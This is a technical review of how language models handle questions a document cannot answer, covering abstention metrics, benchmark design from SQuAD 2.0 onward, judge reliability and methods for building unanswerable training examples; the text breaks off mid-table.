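# Why language models answer questions a document cannot answer, and how training data shapes abstention

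## Unanswerable questions about documents, and how abstention is measured

People use large language models to answer questions about contracts, medical reports, manuals and other documents. When a document doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so, but it often gives a definite answer instead. Researchers have measured this failure since the late 2010s, first in small systems built for reading tests such as the 2018 dataset SQuAD 2.0, and later in general chat models. Much of their work concerns training, because the examples and rewards used to train a model affect how readily it declines to answer.

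A short notice is enough to show the basic cases:

> The Linden Street library will show a film about the Apollo 11 mission on Friday at 7 p.m. Doors open at 6.30. Entry is free.

Someone reading the notice might ask when the film starts, how long it is, and in what year Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The notice gives the start time, but not the running time or anything from which a reader could work it out. It doesn't give the year of the landing either, though a language model can supply 1969 from its training.

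An unanswerable question is one whose answer the document neither states nor implies. The question of how long before the film the doors open is answerable, because a reader can subtract one time from the other and get half an hour. (A Google study later formally defined a related idea, "sufficient context".) The running-time question is unanswerable, and so is the Apollo question, even though many people could answer it from memory. Abstention means declining to give an answer because the information is missing, for instance by replying that the notice gives no running time. An unsupported answer is a definite answer to an unanswerable question. "Ninety minutes" would be unsupported even if the film did last ninety minutes. The year 1969 comes from parametric knowledge, which is information a model learned in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

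Abstention here means declining to answer because the model has no basis for a reliable answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call this epistemic abstention and distinguish it from safety refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a poison, where the model may well know the answer. Papers differ on whether abstention includes safety refusal. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, left safety prompts out of their collection of 20 datasets, while the survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Know Your Limits*, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. Anyone comparing abstention rates across papers has to check whether they include safety refusals.

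### Two standards for one question

Under strict grounding, a model may answer only from the document, so it should abstain on the Apollo question. Under a helpfulness standard, a model should answer if it knows, so it should say 1969. A lawyer who asks what notice period a contract sets does not want to hear what is usual in the industry, but a library visitor would find an abstention about Apollo 11 pedantic. Whoever builds a test has to choose a standard, because the question alone does not determine whether the correct label is "abstain" or "answer".

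In practice, the prompt usually sets the standard for when a model should answer, and models follow it closely. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) asked six models 125 factual questions under two prompts. The strict prompt told them to use "only the provided facts", and the permissive one invited them to add their own knowledge. When no facts were supplied, the same models scored 0.299 under the permissive prompt and 0.035 under the strict one, on a scale from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. Canedo had earlier found that supplying facts seemed to do harm on questions requiring three or four linked steps, but that comparison used the strict prompt with facts and the permissive prompt without them. Canedo later retracted the finding because the difference in instructions had produced it.

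The choice matters a lot in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches passages and places them in the prompt before the model answers. A failed search often returns passages on the right topic that lack the fact the user wanted. *ERA* (2026) describes a training method that follows the helpfulness standard. If the passages are useless but the model knows the answer, training favours answering from memory. If neither the passages nor the model's memory contains the answer, training favours abstention and treats even the correct answer as a bad response, because the model could only have guessed it.

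A test under the helpfulness standard therefore needs questions that can't be answered from either source. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote such questions about the video game Minecraft. They froze the game's wiki at 31 March 2025, let models search only that copy, and asked about items that appeared on wiki pages created later. To check whether the models had seen the new pages in training, they also asked the questions without search. The best model scored 19.8%. They attribute this to lucky guesses based on older game rules, because the model's published knowledge cut-off predates all the new pages.

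### Where the knowledge and the habits come from

A model acquires most of its parametric knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example prompts paired with desired responses, so that it learns to follow instructions. In preference tuning, people or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose correct results are known, a program scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this sequence as typical of current models. Work on abstention has concentrated on the later stages, and Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention in pretraining when they surveyed the field.

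### The measures, on one example

Suppose a test under strict grounding has 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. A model answers 90 of the answerable questions, 80 of them correctly. It abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones.

| | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answerable questions | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 unanswerable questions | none possible | 40 | 60 |

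Most measures in the field are calculated from a table like this one. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole evaluation on one. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, here 60 of 70, or 86%. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, here 130 of 200, or 65%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, here 80 of 130, or 62%. Over-abstention is abstaining on a question that the document does answer. The top row shows ten such abstentions, which is 10% of the answerable questions.

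None of these figures means much alone. A model that abstains on everything has a recall of 100%, and a model can reach high selective accuracy by answering very few questions. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark for financial reasoning, a detector predicted which questions were unanswerable as they stood, and the model answered only the others. Selective accuracy rose from 57.55% to 85.92%, but coverage dropped to 23.7%, and the detector held back 53.3% of the questions that experts considered answerable. The detector was still better than chance, since abstaining at random just as often left selective accuracy almost unchanged at 57.56%.

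Papers also define "recall" differently. Wen and colleagues add wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, presumably because the model should have abstained on those questions too. In the example, this gives 60 out of 110, or 55%. The Arctic-science benchmark in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses the same definition. Kirichenko and colleagues leave those wrong answers out, as do Thakur and colleagues, who call the measure the correct abstention rate.

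### Why the mix of a test set matters

Now suppose the model behaves the same way on a test where only 5% of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. It correctly abstains on 30 of the 50 unanswerable questions (60%) and mistakenly abstains on 95 of the 950 answerable ones (10%). Its precision is now 30 out of 125.

| Measure | 50% unanswerable | 5% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 60% | 60% |
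| Over-abstention | 10% | 10% |
| Abstention precision | 86% | 24% |
| Coverage | 65% | 88% |
| Selective accuracy | 62% | 87% |
| Recall in the variant of Wen and colleagues | 55% | 21% |

Precision fell by 62 percentage points and selective accuracy rose by 25, although the model did not change. If *p* is the share of unanswerable questions, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of over-abstention, then precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, wrong abstentions outnumber correct ones even if *f* is modest, just as a good medical test yields mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. Recall and over-abstention do not depend on *p*, because each is measured on only one class of question.

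The share of unanswerable questions varies enough between published test sets to change precision substantially. In the contract-reading test analysed in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), 70.3% of the questions have no answer. The example model would have 93% precision on that test, but 40% on a test with 10% unanswerable questions. The *FinExam-10K* detector had 65% precision on a roughly balanced sample. *FinExam-10K* as a whole has about three answerable questions for each unanswerable one, and the same error rates would imply a precision of about 39%. Plain accuracy can mislead too. A program that found no clause in any contract would be right on 70.3% of the contract questions, while the system under study returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions that had no answer.

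The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can even change which system scores higher. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared several RAG systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of them unanswerable, and graded each response from 0 to 2. On the 90 answerable questions, two simplified versions of their own system scored about 0.1 above a plain RAG system. Over all 100, they scored slightly below it, because the plain system abstained on all ten unanswerable questions and received full marks for them. Neither difference was statistically clear. Reporting a separate rate for each class, as Thakur and colleagues do with their 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, avoids this problem because the rates would stay the same, apart from sampling error, if the mix changed.

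### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Every count so far assumes that someone has sorted the responses. The simplest way to do this is to tell the model in the prompt to write "N/A" when the information is missing, then have a program look for an exact match. This method is easy and anyone can repeat it, but it misses abstentions worded differently, such as a response that correctly says the notice gives no running time.

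Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by including an option such as "none of these", but the option changes how models answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers to some questions about long texts. Without a "none" option, models gave false answers to between 17% and 100% of the affected questions. With one, they gave false answers to between 10% and 56%, but ten of the eleven models also abstained more often on questions they could have answered. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test format.

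To detect abstentions in free text, earlier studies searched for key phrases or measured how close a response lay to stock abstentions in a numerical representation of meaning. Kirichenko and colleagues judged the second approach too narrow for the many ways a model can decline, so they had a second language model read each question and response and judge whether the response was an abstention. They labelled 300 responses by hand, using half to tune the judge and half for the final test. The judge they chose, the small model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It caught 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it flagged were real abstentions. GPT-4o caught fewer, 77%, but 96% of those it flagged were real. A judge that catches 83% would find only 50 of the 60 correct abstentions in the worked example, though its false alarms would push the total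 back up. The judge's prompt also includes the label that marks whether the model ought to abstain, which could bias its verdict even though the prompt warns that the label may be wrong.

Judges do very well in some studies and badly in others. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks, the judge differed from the majority of three human raters on 4 of 200 responses. The judge in *DeclineCraft* matched the human majority on 96% of 70 responses. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), however, an automatic detector flagged 43 of 100 responses as abstentions while people found 33, and only 70% of its flags were right. Most of its mistakes were on responses that explained at length why the information was insufficient but then gave a definite answer. It also misclassified plain answers such as "No" or "Neither". Such errors can affect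 training as well as reported results. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses one judge prompt, which sorts answers into correct, incorrect and abstention, both to reward the model in training and to evaluate it afterwards. If such a judge consistently misclassified one kind of answer, the error would shape the model and the evaluation would not reveal it.

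### Responses that do both

Mixed responses are hard for people to classify as well. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for responses that state that the model cannot answer and then offer a guess. In the *MARO* comparison, the main system never cleanly declined any of the ten unanswerable questions. In its first run, it answered one outright and hedged on the other nine, acknowledging that the information was missing and then supplying related information. Its recall is 90% if hedges count as abstentions and zero if they count as answers. Khoeurn and colleagues therefore report clean refusals, hedges and answers separately. The yes-or-no field of their judge agreed with human verdicts on only 45 of 80 responses to unanswerable questions, while a set of simple rules agreed on 67.

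There is no common convention for scoring responses that only partly abstain. *AgentAbstain* accepts a partial abstention as an abstention if the model blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts any candidate answer, however hedged, as a failure to abstain. Lim and colleagues have their judge return two verdicts, one on whether the response abstains and one on whether it attempts an answer, so a mixed response is recorded as both. This seems the better practice, since a reader who prefers a different rule can recount the results.

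A model can also deny that the question makes sense. Thakur and colleagues asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki did not document the item until July 2025. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without search, made up the number 8. Qwen3 32B said the item did not exist and gave the points for golden horse armour instead. The strict rule in *DeclineCraft* accepts only the Gemma response, because a model whose sources end in March 2025 has no grounds for ruling out a later addition. Such denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions when models had no search. Under a lenient rule that counted them as abstentions, the findings about retrieval held, but those about newer models and step-by-step "thinking" changed.

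### Pairs that differ in one fact

Even a model that detects every unanswerable question in a test may abstain for the wrong reason. If the unanswerable questions are longer, vaguer or about odder subjects than the answerable ones, the model can use these surface cues as a shortcut instead of checking the document. Thakur and colleagues guarded against this by discarding questions with words like "new" or "recently", which would have revealed that the question was a late addition. A more thorough solution is to make the questions in matched pairs, changing as little as possible in an answerable question to make it unanswerable. For example, the instructions for generating pairs in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) are to remove the year or edition number that limits a question to one answer and leave the rest of the wording alone.

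Pairs also allow stricter scoring. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, reports "dual accuracy", which gives credit only if the model answers the answerable question correctly and abstains on its unanswerable twin. Models that always answer and models that always abstain both score zero. If the 200 questions in the worked example formed 100 pairs, dual accuracy would be between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the 80 correct answers and 60 correct abstentions fell in the same pairs.

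Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took the idea down to a single deleted line. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle lists sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations (16 on average), and the solver has to work out the rules and translate further sentences. Everything necessary is in the list. For each listed example they computed a Question Damage Score:

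*D*(*j*) = the number of questions that need at least one word found in example *j* and in no other example.

A question "needs" a word here if the word occurs in the question or in its official answer. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word *hoti* ("is") appears only in the third example, and two questions need it, so that example scores 2. Deleting that example makes those two questions unanswerable and leaves the others unaffected. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. In the other seven, the evidence was repeated enough that deleting any one example would not make a question unanswerable.

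Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 then attempted every puzzle in its original form and in two altered copies, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the highest-scoring example. The prompt told them to rely on the examples alone and to write "N/A" if these were not enough. GPT-5.4 abstained or returned nothing on 2 of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. On 9 of those 30, Claude had also abstained on the original puzzle. The other 21 split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), even though a random deletion often removes nothing that matters. Excluding puzzles where the model also abstained on the original leaves 2 abstentions for Gemini and none for GPT-5.4. Without the originals for comparison, all 38 abstentions would have seemed to result from the missing example.

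The score is approximate because it treats words as indivisible, and in many languages a solver can rebuild a missing word from parts that recur elsewhere in the list. Majmudar and Filatova gave the three models the answer keys and asked whether the 46 vulnerable puzzles were still solvable after the targeted deletion. Gemini classified 33 of them as unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. So some of the answers that look unsupported may rest on sound inference, though others probably do not. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the loss of an example that Gemini, as judge, had marked as essential. The rise may be chance, since each model made one attempt per version, or the puzzle may have been in Gemini's training data, since the Olympiad publishes its problems. Exact-match scoring gives full marks to a recalled answer, even though the prompt required strict grounding.

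## SQuAD and what a reader learns when every training question has an answer

In 2016 a group at Stanford University released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The group paid online workers $9 an hour to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it, and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). Each correct answer is therefore a span, meaning a run of consecutive words in the paragraph. Spans are easy to mark because a program can compare them word by word. The procedure also excluded unanswerable questions, since every question needed a highlighted answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that the training portion of SQuAD 1.1, the version most researchers used, has 87,599 questions, none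 of them unanswerable.

SQuAD still included a few doubtful questions. A second set of workers answered the development and test questions, and for 2.6% of them, at least one worker left the answer blank.

Systems trained on SQuAD, called readers, could answer only by selecting a span of the passage. Researchers scored them on exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "1996", the answer "in 1996" gets 0 for exact match and 0.67 for F1. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100. A blank answer would have earned nothing, so a guess could raise the score but never lower it. The same incentive appeared years later in reinforcement learning.

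### Two datasets that set their unanswerable questions aside

Other groups soon collected questions in ways that did produce unanswerable ones. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this deliberately in *NewsQA*. Their question writers saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, so they sometimes asked about things the article never mentioned. Other workers then read the whole article and either highlighted an answer or chose a "null" option. They agreed on "null" for 9.5% of the 119,633 questions. Trischler and colleagues called the ability to recognise inadequate information important and "as yet overlooked". They nevertheless ran their experiments only on questions with an agreed answer and, in a footnote, left the unanswerable ones for future work.

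For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) started from some 95,000 quiz questions and searched Wikipedia and the web for documents that might answer them. Many of the documents did not contain the answer, so the researchers removed these from the main dataset and released the unfiltered collection separately. Here too, they note in a footnote that the data could support a task in which "the model must learn when to abstain", but leave that task for later.

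The TriviaQA filter only checked whether the answer's words occurred somewhere in the document. One question is which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*, so a document that describes it as a 1961 war film passes the filter even if it doesn't link the film to the campaign. When a person checked samples from the development and test sets, the documents held enough evidence for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. If the training data are similar, between a fifth and a quarter of the training questions could not be answered from their documents, but training still rewarded the model for giving the labelled answer.

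### Picking the best span is enough

When every question has an answer in the paragraph, a reader never has to establish that a span answers the question, only that it looks better than the other spans. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described a rule of thumb that often suffices: choose a span of the type the question calls for, close to words that also occur in the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists several palaces and churches, each followed by dates in brackets. "When" calls for a date, and the dates next to the church's name are 1688–1692, so a reader can answer correctly without working out that the dates refer to construction.

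Weissenborn and colleagues built a small network called FastQA to see how far the rule would go. Part of its input is a yes-or-no feature marking each passage word that also appears in the question. Adding this feature to a plain network raised its F1 on the development set from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, within a point of the best rival single system on the leaderboard at the end of 2016. They then checked a sample of its answers by hand and found that the rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers. They could also attribute about 35 of 55 errors to it.

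Word overlap alone is often enough to find the sentence containing the answer in SQuAD. Trischler and colleagues wrote a program that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving rarer words more weight. It found the right sentence 79.4% of the time on SQuAD but only 35.4% on NewsQA, whose question writers had not seen the article.

A reader that follows this rule has no reason to abstain. If asked how long the film at the Linden Street library is, it might well answer "7 p.m.", a time that appears near the word "film".

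Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exploited this habit by ending SQuAD paragraphs with an added sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph names John Elway. The added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. BiDAF, a leading reader, switched its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang chose the most damaging of up to five such sentences for each question. With one randomly chosen sentence, it fell to about 47, while human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The questions all remained answerable, so the experiment did not measure abstention, but a reader that chooses Jeff Dean over the right answer would probably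 also choose him if the right answer were missing.

### Why high confidence does not mean that an answer exists

It might seem that a reader could abstain whenever its confidence is low. The trouble lies in how these systems calculate confidence. A reader gives each candidate span a score, which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the probability of span *i* is:

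*P*(*i*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*sₙ*))

Suppose a passage has two candidate spans, with scores of 2 and 0. The first gets a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88. Now suppose that neither candidate in another passage fits the question, and the reader scores them −8 and −10. The first again gets 0.88, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Since the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, it can show which span is best but not whether any span is right.

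More training of the same kind does not help. For each question, training reduces a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct span. If the first span is correct, the loss is 0.13 in both cases, so training has no reason to prefer scores around 2 to scores around −8. (Actual readers usually score the first and last word of the span separately and multiply the two probabilities, but the same argument applies to each.)

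Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, made this argument and showed the effects. They ran a reader on several paragraphs of an article separately and kept the span with the highest raw score, before softmax. The highest-scoring span was often wrong because training had never required scores from different paragraphs to be comparable. For a question about the number of tree species in the rainforest, the reader scored "1,160,000", an area in square miles, above the correct "1,100" in another paragraph. For a question about who Warsz was, it scored Maria Skłodowska-Curie, whom one paragraph names as a famous native of Warsaw, above the correct "nobleman". Both wrong answers were of the type the question called for, a number and a person. Clark and Gardner suggested that a reader trained only on paragraphs with answers becomes too confident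 in patterns that work only when an answer is present. On whole SQuAD articles, this reader's F1 began to fall when it was given more than two paragraphs.

### Adding a "no answer" option

One solution is to treat "no answer" as another candidate alongside the spans. In the simplest version, it has a fixed score of 0 and is included in the softmax with the span scores.

| Scores of the two spans | Probability of the better span, without the option | Probability of "no answer", scored 0 |
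|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| −8 and −10 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |

The option gives the scores a fixed point of comparison, so their absolute level now matters. But the results in the table are sensible only because the bad spans happen to score far below zero. In a reader trained without the option, the correct span in an answerable passage could just as easily score −8, and the reader would then wrongly abstain.

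Including a "no answer" option during training does not teach a reader to abstain if every training question has an answer. Let *z* be the score of "no answer" and *p* its probability. On an answerable question, the loss increases with *z* at a rate of *p*, which is always positive, so training pushes *z* down relative to the span scores. On an unanswerable question, the rate is *p* − 1, which is negative, so training pushes *z* up. Without unanswerable questions, nothing offsets the downward push, and the reader learns never to choose "no answer". When the training set contains both kinds and *z* includes an adjustable constant, the two effects balance when the average of *p* over the training set equals the share of unanswerable questions in it.

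Levy, Seo and colleagues had already built such a reader in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017). They wanted to fill a database with facts by asking questions about single sentences, many of which would not contain the answer. They gave BiDAF a "no answer" option whose score was one trainable constant, and described this as learning a threshold that the best span has to beat. Half the questions in their training sets were unanswerable. To make these, they paired a question about a person with a sentence that stated a different fact about the same person, such as a question about Angela Merkel's husband with a sentence about her being a politician.

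That sentence is an easy case because it names nobody she could be married to. Levy and colleagues examined 40 of their negative examples and found an incorrect answer of the right type in only 14, or 35%. In one of these, the question asks whom John McCain married and the sentence says that he chose Sarah Palin as his running mate. Their reader gave an unsupported answer to 2 of the 14 and to 1 of the other 26. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but a reader could reject most of the 40 examples by checking types alone.

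Clark and Gardner used a more flexible no-answer option. A small additional network calculated *z* separately for each question and paragraph, and they trained it on paragraphs with and without the answer. F1 on standard SQuAD barely changed, at 80.7 with the option and 80.8 without it. But the test always used the reader's best span, so a tendency to abstain too often could not lower the score.

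*A Talker Ensemble* (2018) describes a University of Wrocław chatbot that used FastQA to answer questions from Wikipedia. FastQA often gave nonsensical answers when the text was off-topic, so the developers added a marker to the end of each paragraph that the model could select instead of a span of text. They then trained it on SQuAD questions paired with other Wikipedia paragraphs, most of which did not contain the answer. The retrained model rejected 87% of the paragraphs that lacked an answer, but its F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions was only 58, compared with about 76 for FastQA in its designers' own tests. The developers judged the drop too large and left the feature out.

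### How workers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions

By 2018 some systems had passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang thought that one root cause of the weaknesses described above was the guarantee that every question had an answer. They therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs and released the result as SQuAD 2.0. Each new question had to be relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a reader could tell from low word overlap that it was unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer, a span of the type the question called for, so that checking types would not be enough.

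The workers saw each paragraph with its existing SQuAD questions and wrote up to five new ones that mentioned people, places or things in the paragraph but were impossible to answer from it. After each question they highlighted a plausible but wrong answer in the paragraph. The instructions suggested changing an existing question. In the sample paragraph, the United Nations Development Programme calls decentralisation a way of life and a state of mind. Replacing the Programme with "the local government" in a question about this definition makes the question unanswerable, and the original answer becomes the plausible but wrong one. The recommended time was seven minutes per paragraph, and the pay was $10.50 an hour. To remove careless work, Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded a worker's questions on any article for which that worker had written 25 or fewer.

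They then inspected 100 of the new questions from the development set and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A name, number or date replaced by another | 21% | The paragraph gives a sea-level projection from the third assessment report, and the question asks about the fourth |
| An antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread, and the question asks whose extinction made them decline |
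| A condition incompatible with the text | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally |
| A negation added or removed | 9% | Pharmacies outsource some preparations, and the question asks which functions they have never outsourced |
| A condition that nothing in the text meets | 4% | Troops left a city and later returned, and the question asks after which battle they left for good |
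| Other questions the text does not settle | 24% | A study names the bacterium behind the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it |
| Answerable after all | 7% | |

The last row is an error rate. If it held for the whole test set, where 48.9% of questions are labeled unanswerable, a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points of F1 for correctly answering questions that the workers had meant to be unanswerable. The rate comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high.

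### Setting the threshold

The SQuAD 2.0 training set has 130,319 questions, of which 43,498, or 33%, are unanswerable. In the development and test sets, about half are. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three existing readers that had a "no answer" option. One was from Levy and colleagues, and the other two were versions of Clark and Gardner's. Each reader abstained when its probability of "no answer" was above a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set and used it on the test set. This did slightly better than choosing the most probable option, and they suggested the reason might be that the proportion of unanswerable questions differs between the training set and the other two sets.

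Suppose a reader's probabilities are accurate for the training mix, with about two answerable questions for each unanswerable one. Moving to an even mix doubles the odds that any given question is unanswerable, so a question to which the reader assigns a 0.33 probability of being unanswerable now has even odds. If the aim is to abstain whenever "no answer" is more likely than not, the threshold should be about 0.33 instead of 0.5. For a test with only 5% unanswerable questions, it should be about 0.9. A threshold tuned on one mix can therefore cause a lot of over-abstention on another, even if the reader and the kinds of question stay the same.

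### The scores in 2018

The best of the three readers used ELMo, word representations from a language model trained on a large body of text. That reader's design scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 F1 when retrained and tested on SQuAD 2.0.

| | SQuAD 1.1 test, F1 | SQuAD 2.0 test, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader from Levy and colleagues | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Clark and Gardner's reader | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| Clark and Gardner's reader with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
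| Humans | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Abstaining on every question | 0 | 48.9 |

On SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 100 and any answer scores 0. A program that always abstains therefore scores 48.9, the percentage of unanswerable questions in the test set. The best reader, trained on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions, scored 66.3, and humans scored 89.5. A reader that could not abstain would score about 44, less than the program that always abstains, even if it still scored 85.8 on the answerable questions.

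Ho, Zhou and He (2021), in *When to Fold'em*, trained BiDAF on SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 and found a similar gap, with best F1 scores of about 76 and 61. They attributed the drop to BiDAF always finding an answer in the text, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a reader that always answers could not score above about 50 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable. The code they built on included a version of BiDAF with a "no answer" option, so their reader probably did abstain on some questions.

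The distractors worked as intended. On the development set, 49% to 55% of the three readers' unsupported answers exactly matched the plausible answer the worker had highlighted. The same spans accounted for 46% of people's unsupported answers, though people gave far fewer such answers overall. The two requirements also seem to have made the task harder. When Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the workers' questions with unanswerable ones produced by a program, the best reader scored at least 15 points higher.

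### Passing the human score

The first entries on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard date from 30 May 2018. Less than ten months later, on 20 March 2019, an entry beat the human score on both measures for the first time, with 89.474 F1 against 89.452 for humans. It came from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK, and combined several models based on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. By June 2021 the highest F1 score was 93.2.

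The human score doesn't measure how well a careful reader could do. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended that workers spend one minute on each question, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question, and took a majority vote. They broke ties in favour of answering, which would have turned some abstentions into wrong answers. A system can also gain an advantage over people by learning the habits of the workers who wrote the questions, including their mistakes, because its training questions came from the same process as the test questions.

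A combined score is also a poor measure of abstention. An F1 of 93.2 could come from a system that abstains on every unanswerable question and scores 87 on the answerable ones, or from one that answers a tenth of the unanswerable questions and scores 96 on the answerable ones. The difference would matter to someone using the system to read contracts.

SQuAD scores also appeared to depend on the kind of text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new test sets for SQuAD readers. They found no sign on new Wikipedia paragraphs that years of competition on one test set had inflated the scores. But average F1 dropped by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people did about as well on all of them. The tests did not cover abstention, so separate experiments were needed to find out whether a reader that had learned to abstain on SQuAD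 2.0 would also abstain on other kinds of unanswerable questions.

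## Three ways of making unanswerable examples, and what each teaches

Models learn to abstain by training on unanswerable examples, and researchers have made most of these in one of three ways. The easiest is to keep a question and swap its passage for a random one, such as pairing the question about the length of the Linden Street film with a paragraph about volcanoes. The second is to keep the passage and write a misleading question that it can't answer, as the SQuAD 2.0 workers did. For example, a worker might ask when the library will show its film about Apollo 13. The third starts from real searches. Someone searches for "apollo 11 film running time", the search engine returns the library's notice, and an annotator confirms that the notice gives no running time.

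A model should abstain in all three cases, but each tests a different skill. The model can reject the volcano paragraph on topic alone. For the Apollo 13 question, it has to notice one wrong number. In the search example, the notice is on the right subject and doesn't conflict with the query, so the model has to recognize that the requested fact is missing.

### Random passages

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, used random passages to help separate the information in a text from what a model learned in training. They trained Google's T5, which writes out its answers instead of selecting a span of the passage, on Natural Questions, Google's dataset of real search queries and Wikipedia pages. They took 85,540 queries, each with a known answer and a passage containing it, and made two copies of each, one with a blank passage and one with a random passage. The correct response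 to both copies was "unanswerable". One example pairs a question about which country borders both Belarus and Romania with a passage about Rama, the prince of Hindu legend.

All the models trained this way abstained whenever the passage was blank, but random passages were harder. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, abstained on only 27.7% of them, although a third of its training examples had random passages. The figure rose to 99.3% when Neeman and colleagues added 30,653 counterfactual examples, which replace the answer in the passage with another name. In one, the passage says that Brazil borders Belarus and Romania, so the correct response is "Brazil".

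A likely reason is that the passage and the model's memory usually agree in ordinary training examples, so a model can do well without using the passage. One variant of the model gave two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. Without counterfactual training, its two answers were identical whenever it failed to abstain on a random passage.

### Passages on the right topic

Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, asked whether abstention learned from random passages would carry over to passages returned by a search step. They trained T5-XL (about 3 billion parameters) on the *DisentQA* data without the counterfactual examples. Then they had ChatGPT write two sets of harder test passages.

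Passages in the first set discuss the question without giving the answer. For example, when the question is who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the passage says only that an actor brought the character convincingly to life. Passages in the second set mention the answer in a different context. For the same question, the passage describes the actor, Jack Gleeson, walking through Dublin and going home to paint. The table gives the share of passages on which the model abstained.

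| Negative examples in training | Random passage | About the question | Mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
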